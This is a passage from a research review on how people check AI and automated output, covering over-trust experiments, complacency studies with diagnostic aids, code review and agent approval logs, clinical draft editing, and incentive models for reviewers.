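The stronger sign of over-trust is that people with AI so rarely said "I don't know". Saying so takes no effort, and under the payment rule it was the better choice for anyone with less than an even chance of being right. People with AI gave 17% correct answers and 81% wrong ones, which works out to a loss of about 38 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 8 cents, and always saying "I don't know" would have lost nothing. Answering would have made sense if the AI group's confidence of 74 out of 100 had been accurate, but it was far too high.

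Reminding people of the payments before each question helped a little. In an experiment with 843 people, those with AI said "I don't know" 2% of the time without payments and 8% with them, compared with 32% and 41% for people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Incentives reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

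The experiment doesn't measure how much people over-trust AI in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions that their AI would get wrong. Participants with good experiences of AI had little reason to expect that.

### Fluent answers and accurate answers

People might check an AI's drafts less whether the drafts become more accurate or only better written. Greater accuracy leaves fewer errors for reviewers to miss. But if only the writing improves, the number of errors stays the same, and the finished work gets worse if reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

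In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues varied how they presented the AI's answer but kept the answer the same. Some participants had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a line that gave its answer as the correct one. On the fifth question, where the AI was always wrong, 42% of those who had a conversation accepted its answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the line.

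The conversations also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Among participants without feedback, the assistant persuaded them on the first four questions 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With the bare line, it persuaded them 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. The conversations made people accept more wrong answers, but the increase was larger for right ones. A conversation contains reasons as well as smooth sentences, and people can sometimes use those reasons to spot a mistake.

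Explanations can also discourage people from investigating further. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which explanations led people to rate AI answers more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on the wrong answers. Asking a follow-up question is a simple way to check an answer, so this is some of the better evidence that an answer can reduce effort by seeming complete. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that people also accepted AI answers more often with an AI-written explanation than with only the source document. Acceptance rose for lists and summaries too, which are harder to check, and the paper suggests that people may have been avoiding effort.

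*The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on chatbots' warmth, found that 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but people who opened more web pages outside the chatbot were not more accurate. The paper concludes that warmth nudged people towards trusting the chatbot when they were unsure. Some people consulted other sources and still went with the chatbot's answer, so counting clicks would overstate how effective their checking was.

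People sometimes check so little that the accuracy of the sources can hardly affect them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded how often people hovered over or clicked on the references in chatbots' answers. Both rates were low for every chatbot, including those with less accurate references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. People were generally satisfied with the answers. The paper suggests that they judged answers by how plausible they seemed, but the chatbots differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of accuracy or fluency.

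Fluent text may also lead people to edit less. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three research paper abstracts each. The abstracts were either the published originals or versions that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. Only some participants knew whether a person or GPT-4o had written them. Participants received $15 for taking part and a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted a randomly chosen abstract.

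When people didn't know the source, they found the AI-written abstracts more readable and made fewer changes to them than to the human-written ones. When they knew the source, they changed both kinds about equally, mainly because they made fewer changes to the human-written abstracts. Knowing that an abstract came from AI made little difference to how much they changed it. The abstracts were the same in both cases, so part of the original gap in editing depended on what people believed about the source.

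The researchers recorded every keystroke, which shows in detail how people edited but is a poor measure of how carefully they checked. Someone can compare every claim with the source and change nothing, or polish a sentence without asking whether it is true. The researchers also didn't plant any errors, so the experiment can't show what share of errors people catch. Reviewers accepted the edited AI abstracts about as often as the edited human ones, which suggests that the lighter editing was reasonable for text that already read well.

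Researchers could test whether fluency reduces checking independently of accuracy by giving people right and wrong answers, each in both polished and clumsy wording. They would also need to record what people looked up, as *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) did by logging whether participants followed an AI's links or searched the web themselves. If people looked up less when the wording was polished, for both right and wrong answers, fluency would be the cause.

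## Studies that compare checking with a standard

A person can check as much as is sensible and still miss an error, as some inspectors in Cymek's X-ray experiment may have done. To show that someone checked too little, a researcher has to say how much checking would have been enough and then measure how much the person did.

### How often should someone look?

In 2000, researchers commonly inferred that operators were complacent if they missed failures. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that year that nobody can call an operator complacent without first stating the optimal rate of checking, because even someone who checks at that rate will miss some failures.

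In the gauge task, a failure stayed visible for ten seconds, and every glance at the gauges took time from the joystick. If the best balance was one glance every 20 seconds, someone who kept exactly to that rate would catch half the failures, and someone who caught 80% would probably be neglecting the joystick. The gauge experiments compared groups of people with each other, so they show which groups caught less, but not whether anyone watched too little. Similarly, a reviewer can miss many errors in drafts without checking too little. The calibrated reviewer in Lijo's example misses 42% of errors when 2% of drafts are faulty.

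Engineers' models of monitoring similarly assume that whether people look at something depends on what they expect to gain and how much effort looking takes. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) explain in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* that some theorists conclude it is adaptive to check a machine less when it has a good record.

Parasuraman and Manzey responded in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, accepting that complacency means checking below some standard and that turning to other work may be rational when the machine is reliable. But they treated complacency as a problem of attention. They concluded that it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. The findings on experts and practice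 count against inexperience as the cause, but they don't show that the neglect is a mistake, since an expert who has learned that a machine rarely fails has good reason to attend to other work.

Some researchers hold that we can infer complacency only after an error has occurred. Merritt and colleagues call this somewhat circular, because it defines complacency partly by the result that complacency is supposed to explain. This approach also excludes anyone who checks nothing but never happens to encounter a failure.

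### Counting the readings people open

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a simulator at the Berlin Institute of Technology that makes checking easy to count. Participants look after the air supply of a space capsule. When a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, an alarm comes on and an automated aid names the cause. Participants then order a repair, which takes 60 seconds and works only if it targets the right cause. Until a repair succeeds, they have to control the faulty system by hand. They also have two smaller jobs, including noting the carbon dioxide level every minute.

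The readings that would confirm the aid's diagnosis are hidden. Each one appears for ten seconds when the participant clicks on it, so the computer records which ones they open. For most faults, two to four particular readings are enough to confirm the diagnosis. By the researchers' standard, a participant has fully checked a diagnosis if they opened every reading needed to confirm it before ordering the repair.

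Manzey and colleagues discuss two 2008 experiments that used this method, one by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey and the other by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants accepted it in the first experiment and 75% in the second. Those who accepted it had generally been following the aid without checking it properly. Of the participants who had opened all the necessary readings, only a minority accepted the wrong diagnosis.

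The Berlin laboratory also used the simulator to test 32 engineering students in two sessions a week apart, one during the day and one at night after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one near the end of the second session. Of the 16 students whose second session was during the day, seven accepted the wrong diagnosis.

| Share of the needed readings opened | Seven who accepted the wrong diagnosis | Nine who rejected it |
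|---|---|---|
| Average with the aid in that session | 75.5% | 94.9% |
| For the wrong diagnosis | 61.5% | 100% |

The seven fell short of the standard even though the researchers had warned them to check. But the standard is a complete check, which may be more than the optimal amount that Moray and Inagaki asked for. Suppose a full check takes 15 seconds. If one diagnosis in 37 is wrong, someone who checks every one spends about nine minutes for each error caught, while a wrong repair wastes little more than one minute. Checking everything makes sense only if a wrong repair does at least as much harm as losing nine minutes. It certainly would for a real crew short of oxygen, but a student in a simulation might reasonably think it doesn't.

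The students checked more at night. They opened 97% of the needed readings, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. Only one of the 16 who saw the wrong diagnosis at night accepted it (p ≈ 0.04 against the daytime group, Fisher's exact test). Perhaps they knew they were more prone to mistakes and took more care, though at the expense of one of the smaller jobs, where they responded more slowly. The result fits poorly with the view that people check less mainly because they run out of energy.

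### What people learn from a failure

The warning alone did not make every student check, but seeing an aid fail can make people check more. According to Manzey and colleagues, participants in the 2008 experiments relied more on unchecked diagnoses if they had never seen the aid fail, for example during training.

People who experience one kind of failure may learn to watch only for that kind, though. Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people on the simulator. Some experienced faults that the aid failed to report, while others were only told that failures might happen. Those who had experienced unreported faults later watched for them more carefully and overlooked fewer. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and accepted wrong ones just as readily, as far as such a small experiment can show. Similarly, a reviewer who catches an AI inventing a source might start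 checking sources but still trust its arithmetic.

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people more strongly than a run of good performance did, much as Jones and colleagues found with AI assistants. Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic about training in their review, where they write that it cannot prevent an imperfect aid from biasing people. Both may be right if seeing failures makes people check more, but not enough.

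### Opening the right reading and missing the error

A minority of participants opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three errors: some people don't finish the check, some see that a reading contradicts the aid but discount it, and some look at the contradictory reading without taking it in, which the researchers compare to "looking but not seeing".

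Some pilot errors are hard to blame on a failure to look up information. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which an aid told pilots whether ice had formed on the wings or the tail. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. They didn't have to search for that evidence. Wrong information from the aid hurt their performance more when the aid also recommended what to do.

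Saving effort may still be part of the explanation. Opening a reading takes one click, but working out whether it fits the diagnosis takes thought. A student who has been told to check might open every reading without thinking much about any of them, and a reviewer might open a cited source and only skim it. The log would record a complete check in both cases.

A researcher could learn more by asking people to recall a reading just after they accept the diagnosis. People who remember the contradictory value but explain it away have trusted the aid too much, while those who report the value the diagnosis would have implied probably never took in the real one.

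### Relying too little on good advice

People can also check more than the standard requires. Research on diagnostic aids often finds that people rely too little on good aids. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, summarise findings from Bartlett and McCarley and from later work that people rely more on an aid as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. Their reliance falls further below the best level as the aid improves, and the person and the aid together do worse than they could.

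Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues in which students used an aid that was right 87% of the time to steer a simulated ship away from a collision. The students followed its advice 71% of the time. When they did, the ships passed more than twice as far apart as when they didn't.

Someone who can't tell the aid's good advice from bad, and whose own judgment is worse than the aid's, should always follow it, rather than follow it 87% of the time to match its reliability. With only two directions to choose from, always following the aid gives the right turn on 87% of occasions. Following it at random 87% of the time gives the right turn on 77% of occasions, and following it at random 71% of the time gives 66%.

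Ships' collision rules favour turning right to pass behind the other vessel. Students followed the aid 89% of the time when it recommended this, but 63% of the time when it recommended turning left. They seem to have trusted a familiar rule over the aid, and their ships passed closer together as a result.

Pharmer and colleagues then told 72 students that the aid took the collision rules into account. These students followed it more often than those in the earlier experiment and steered more safely. But the researchers had also changed the aid so that it did consider the rules, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. In a second experiment, showing students how confident the aid was in its advice brought no benefit. Students followed the aid less on harder problems, where it made more errors, although the researchers had expected people to rely on it more when they needed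 help.

Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which changes in an aid's reliability affected people's trust in it more than twice as strongly as they affected reliance on it. Across studies, people who trusted an aid more were not significantly more likely to rely on it. Surveys of how much clinicians trust AI therefore can't replace records of what they check.

Stating an aid's reliability doesn't necessarily help either. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome*, participants classified items with an aid and were told that it was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, or were told nothing about its reliability. Those who believed it was perfect followed it consistently, took half as long and looked at half as many sources of information. The other three groups, including those told it was right 90% of the time, apparently kept checking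 as though they had no aid. It made no difference to most measures of where they looked, and their decisions were less accurate than the aid's.

### Why people reject good advice

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey on why highly reliable decision support often leads to suboptimal performance. The article lists studies of medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and fake reviews in which people using an AI did worse than the AI would have done alone, though it usually improved their decisions.

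The article gives three reasons. The main one, it argues, is that people responsible for a decision need to feel they have contributed to it, so simply approving the AI's recommendation feels wrong even when it is statistically the best policy. People also underestimate how good these systems are, even after seeing the figures. And they trust human judgment more, so they may reject advice from an AI that they would accept from a person.

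The article cites experiments for the second and third reasons but not for the first, which it presents as the most important. The experiment on image concerns described earlier gives some support to the first reason.

Under-reliance in some tasks is compatible with the worry that people check good machines too little in others. A radiologist or baggage screener who checks an AI's answer mostly forms a second opinion from the same image. If that opinion is less accurate than the AI's, acting on it makes the decision worse. Rieger and Manzey (2020) mention earlier research suggesting that people rely more on an aid under time pressure, so with a very good aid, less time to think could improve their decisions. In the capsule, by contrast, the readings usually show whether the diagnosis is right, so a complete check helps. Reviewing an AI draft can involve both kinds of work. A reviewer can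 look up a dose or a sales figure, but has only their own judgment to decide whether a paragraph gives the right emphasis.

The same change in reliability can also reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. Gegoff and colleagues had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from an aid that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. Participants also had to say whether the aid's information was accurate, and they learned after every mission whether they had been right. People with the better aid made faster and more accurate decisions overall, but they were more likely to accept its wrong advice.

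People missed a larger share of the better aid's errors, but this may not have done much harm, because that aid was wrong on about 12 missions and the worse one on about 42. Some participants in each group also saw how the aid had calculated its scores. This led users of the worse aid to reject less correct advice, but it didn't stop users of the better aid from accepting wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues had noted beforehand that such explanations can expose an error only if people do some checking, and that people have less reason to check a reliable aid.

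### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what should happen if people check less because they want to save effort, trust the drafts too much, or fail to stay attentive. It assumes that people saving effort know the true error rate from the start. "Tested" means that researchers have observed people in the relevant situation, whether or not the prediction came true.

| | Saving effort | Over-trust | Failing attention |
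|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes rise | Checks more (partly tested) | Checks more, but still too little (partly tested) | Little lasting change (untested) |
| True error rate disclosed | No change (partly tested) | Checks more (partly tested) | No change (partly tested) |
| Time on task grows | No change (tested) | Checks less as correct drafts accumulate (tested) | Catches fewer errors until a rest (partly tested) |
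| Faulty passage actually read | Finds the error (tested) | Notices the conflict but believes the draft (tested) | Reads the passage and misses the error (tested) |

The payments in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments did little to distinguish between the first two explanations, and the sessions were too short to show whether paying tired reviewers can keep them alert.

Results for time on task are mixed. In the capsule study, students worked with the aid for two hours per session, and their checking did not fall significantly on average. It did fall among the seven who later accepted the wrong diagnosis during the day. They may have come to trust the aid too much, or grown tired of checking. Participants in Møller and colleagues' video experiment also used the AI alone more often from the first round to the last. That could reflect growing over-trust, but it could also reflect people who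 first doubted the AI and correctly learned that it was good. The evidence for failing attention comes mostly from studies of people watching displays.

Cases where people do read the faulty passage are more informative, because the three explanations predict different results. Most people in the capsule study who opened all the readings rejected the wrong diagnosis, so getting people to look would prevent many errors. A minority still accepted it, so looking isn't always enough. However, these were readings on a screen, and an error in a fluent paragraph may be easier to miss.

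Telling reviewers the true error rate should be the cleanest way to separate over-trust from the other two explanations, but the existing experiments don't quite test for over-trust. People told that their aid was 80% or 90% reliable looked at about as much as people told nothing, which counts against over-trust in that task. But the published summary doesn't report how reliable the second group thought the aid was, and they may already have been too suspicious of it. Miyazaki's students knew how rare the tools were and still missed a third of the rarest ones, though they had no AI to trust. A better test would be to ask reviewers of AI drafts how many drafts they think are wrong, tell a random half the true figure, and record what everyone looks up afterwards. If, among reviewers who guessed too low, those told the true figure checked more than those who weren't, over-trust would account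 for at least part of the missing effort.

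## How people review AI work on the job

The evidence from daily work comes from what people say about their checking and from logs of what they approved, edited or rejected.

### What users say

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI: four undergraduates, four graduate students and four working professionals. They asked each to recall times they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully. The answers give reasons for skipping checks but can't show how often people skip them.

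The interviewees said they checked less when the stakes were low, they were short of time, the task didn't interest them, or they were confident in the AI. One would not use AI output directly for anything important. Another checked the AI's work at first but stopped after deciding it was "doing a good job". Most of this seems to be about saving effort, and the concern for stakes fits the experiments in which money made people accept fewer wrong answers.

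Some skipped checks were not deliberate. One interviewee knew they were skipping checks and blamed a lack of discipline, but another said that when very busy, they might not even notice. People can recall only the lapses they noticed, often because something went wrong later, so interviews probably understate how often people fail to pay attention.

One interviewee found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. They said this "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. The interviews couldn't show how long such a change lasts, so the researchers ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python.

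Each participant used a coding agent on six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a fault that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28% of the missed faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after learning how their first three programs had done.

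In both rounds, participants went beyond the automatic checks for about 92% of the programs with silent faults. But they produced evidence of the fault for 57% of these programs in the second round, up from 42% in the first, and they more often understood what they were seeing. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped.

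The effect of a visible failure is less clear. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues cautiously suggest that renewed scrutiny may fade after a single success. However, participants who met the silent fault before the visible one fixed 39%. If the effect of a failure had worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39% instead of dropping to 9%. The 11 cases came from six people, so chance probably accounts for part of the drop.

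Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they had checked. In 79% of cases where they failed to fix a silent fault, they still rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is a problem for surveys that ask people how well they can verify AI work.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Each time, people worked on four maths problems of increasing difficulty, and those who used ChatGPT said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. On the hardest problems, confidence in the solution exceeded actual accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Confidence in being able to prove the solution was about 14 points lower than confidence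 that it was correct.

Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the hard part of solving problems with AI is now verifying the answer. But they asked people whether they felt able to prove an answer, not whether they tried to. The three surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and some people left while others joined, so a change between surveys may only reflect who answered. Accuracy falls from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 81.0%, 66.7% and finally 47.8%, but these figures may come from different surveys, because the first three fit a group of 21 people and the last a group of 23.

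### Code review at one company

Software companies keep more detailed records. A programmer usually submits a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

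| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged into the shared code | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers did more work even though the shares of pull requests they reviewed and commented on fell. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. By these figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. The median reviewer gave about three reviews with comments a month throughout and roughly doubled the number of approvals without comment. About nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review at all. Workload could therefore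 explain much of the change, because reviewers may have been unable to increase their detailed reviews as fast as the code arrived.

Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so a missing human review was not always a reviewer's choice.

Reviewers also don't seem to have gone easier on AI-authored code. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Both kinds were about equally likely to get a human review, but the AI-authored ones drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. They may have been more complicated in ways that size doesn't capture, but we wouldn't expect this result if reviewers had simply come to trust the AI.

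### What merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. A flat merge rate is very weak evidence about scrutiny, because careful reviewers of good code and careless reviewers of bad code both approve most of what they see. The small fall is also ambiguous, since reviewers may have rejected more changes, or programmers may have abandoned more of their own because AI made it easy to try again.

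A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. This is evidence against a sudden, large increase in obvious failures, but it doesn't show that reviewers were as careful as before. If drafts improve while reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors, the number of errors per pull request that get past review can stay the same, and so can the revert rate.

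Lijo's calibrated reviewer would produce this pattern. So would a company where automated reviewers caught the errors that people used to catch.

Counting reverts also misses errors that nobody notices, and people who read less code may notice fewer. It misses faults that programmers repair without undoing the change that caused them, too. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In a rough check, they found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

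### Who uses AI, and for which tasks

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for those that did was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so it seems to come from a few prolific contributors whose work gets little review, rather than from a general tendency to approve AI code without review.

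In early 2024, when the analysis detected no AI use, colleagues reviewed only about half the pull requests from "fleet operators", people who later ran many coding agents. That share later fell below 30% overall, but only to about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. So part of the decline came from changes in which projects were active, and part seems to be a real drop in review.

The paper also reports a decline in human comments per thousand lines of code, and suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. Longer pull requests would also lower that rate. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer who wrote as many comments on each one as before would appear to be doing much less.

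Easier tasks may explain other signs of light review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, possibly because they were narrower in scope. But pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's did, so a quick merge doesn't necessarily mean a careless review.

The evidence in *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, is more worrying. Most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. When they used AI, contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than even core members. The pattern was reversed for code written without AI. The lighter review may be sensible if these contributors mostly use AI for small fixes, but the study doesn't establish which kinds of task they took on.

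### Approving each step or watching the work

Coding agents can also ask for permission as they go. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's own agent, which by default asked users to approve each action. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

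Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The interruptions suggest that these users are still paying attention. But users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt to stop a bad step, which they could otherwise have refused when asked. Turns without approvals may also run longer, which leaves more time for an interruption. The interruption rate could therefore rise even if people watched less closely.

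Users often interrupted the agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic had Claude classify the interruptions, and 32% involved missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Anthropic mentions several other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Some may always have wanted fewer prompts and only later changed the default setting. Software is also unusually easy to test, so people can judge the result without following each step. That approach may not work as well in law or medicine.

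The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than most to trust an agent from the start.

Another possible explanation is that experienced users have learned where trouble is likely. Dissanayake and colleagues found little sign of this in their experiment. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent faults and beginners fixed 17%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less.

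Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs fewer corrections, so this drop doesn't show that staff were checking its work less.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a perfect reviewer would have approved those too, so the 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. Users may reject plans more often because plans are easier to judge or more often wrong.

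Better evidence of careless approval comes from a test with 1,053 paid participants. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of participants refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with its own automated check. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving. The decline within sessions could come from tiredness, a habit of clicking "approve", or trust gained after dozens of harmless prompts.

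### Editing clinical drafts

Clinical software records how much people edit, but a draft may go unedited because it was good. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians left 143 of 960 AI-drafted notes (15%) unedited and changed 9% of the words in the median note. Based on the pilot's error rates given earlier, at least 70% of the notes had no omissions or invented material, so leaving 15% unedited could be reasonable.

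On average, individual physicians changed from 2% to 69% of the words in the AI drafts. Some of that variation reflects specialty, with a median of 8% in family practice and 34% in otolaryngology. The figures cover only 13% of the notes in the pilot, and a single total can't show whether physicians edited less as they got used to the software.

Unedited replies to patients seem to be rarer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI's drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that use of the drafts at the New York health system mentioned earlier rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the AI's instructions. Better drafts may explain that rise just as well as growing trust.

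Clinicians also choose which drafts to use. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated check of 1,570 drafts found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded. The difference was especially large for incomplete answers, data from another patient and greetings with the wrong name, which are all fairly easy to spot. Counting only the edits to drafts that clinicians kept would understate how much they checked, because they had already discarded many of the bad ones.

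Time records give little support to the idea that clinicians stop reading AI drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study at a Dutch hospital, found that clinicians who kept much of a draft wrote their replies faster, but longer reading times cancelled out the saving. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted and conventional notes by the same clinicians in 14 American emergency departments. The clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in AI-assisted notes but spent about as long finishing them (a median of 19.2 minutes, against 18.4). The study didn't assess the notes' accuracy, so it can't show how well the clinicians used that time.

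Use of the software also spread. The median clinician used it for 16% of notes during the main study, but about a year later 77% of active users used it for more than 40% of theirs. If clinicians had started with the visits it handled best, later drafts would cover harder visits. Clinicians might then edit more even if they had become less careful, or edit about the same amount and miss more errors.

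### Data that would separate the explanations

Companies and hospitals could collect most of the missing data, though some of it requires changing how they assign work.

| Possible reason for less checking | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Easier tasks | Reviews of similar tasks, assigned at random to AI or to people |
| Growing skill | Catch rates for the same reviewers over several months, on errors of similar difficulty |
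| Heavier workload | Checking per draft when reviewers get more or fewer drafts for unrelated reasons, such as a colleague's holiday |
| Selection of users | Records of the same people from their first day, including those who later stop using the AI |
| Checking results instead of steps | Logs of the tests people run and the files they open after the agent finishes |

An independent count of errors is needed to tell whether lighter checking did any harm. Experts could examine a random sample of AI drafts before and after review, without knowing which version they were reading. Comparing the two versions would show how often the drafts contained errors, what share of those errors reviewers caught, and how many times reviewers replaced something correct with something wrong.

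The sample would have to be large. If 2% of drafts are faulty, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 faulty ones. If reviewers caught half of those, the estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, which is too wide to detect anything but a very large decline.

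## Keeping review effective when errors become rare

An employer who wants more careful checking can pay reviewers for accurate work. But this incentive costs more as the AI improves, because a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right nearly as often as one who checks.

### Paying for accuracy

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, named this the human–AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, a rational firm might respond by delaying the AI, using it unchecked and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

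A simple case shows how quickly the cost grows. It uses assumptions from Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. A reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and catches an error, if there is one, with probability e. The effort costs the reviewer e²/2, so each further bit of care is harder than the last. The employer pays a reward W for each finished draft that is correct. The reviewer's expected payoff is then

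W × (1 − q(1 − e)) − e²/2

Extra effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate Wq and the cost of effort at the rate e. The reviewer therefore chooses e = Wq, so keeping e at 0.5 requires a reward of W = 0.5/q.

| Draft error rate | Reward per correct draft | Expected pay per draft | Errors caught per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 0.5 |

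The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 per draft in every row. Suppose that 0.1% of drafts are wrong and an escaped error costs the employer 500. Checking at e = 0.5 is then worthwhile, because it prevents an average loss of 0.25 per draft, twice the cost of the effort. But an employer who pays for accuracy has to spend about 500 per draft to get that effort, and nearly all of the money goes to drafts that were already correct before review.

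Yin and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the simple case. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort must grow at least as fast as 1/q. They also consider every other scheme that depends only on whether the finished work is correct, including random spot checks, bonuses for high average accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. The required payment still grows as q falls under all of these schemes, but the minimum they prove is much lower. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, that minimum grows with log(1/q), which triples as q falls from 10% to 0.1%, while 1/q rises a hundredfold.

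The proofs assume that pay can't be negative, which rules out fines. In the simple case, a fine of 500 for each escaped error would motivate the reviewer just as well at q = 0.1%. But few people would take a job with such a fine, even though they would pay it only about once in 2,000 drafts, or 0.25 per draft on average.

The theorems also hold the number of drafts fixed as errors become rarer. An employer who can enlarge the batches has another way to maintain review effort, at least in the simple case. At q = 0.1%, a bonus of about 824 for a flawless batch of 1,000 drafts also keeps e at 0.5, and it costs the employer only about 0.5 per draft. But a reviewer who did exactly what the employer wanted would still lose the whole bonus about 39% of the time, and the employer would have to find out whether all 1,000 drafts were right.

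### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying for something else. The employer puts a known error into a random share ρ (rho) of drafts and pays a bonus b for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. Reviewers can't tell which drafts contain one, so they have to search them all. In the simple case they settle at

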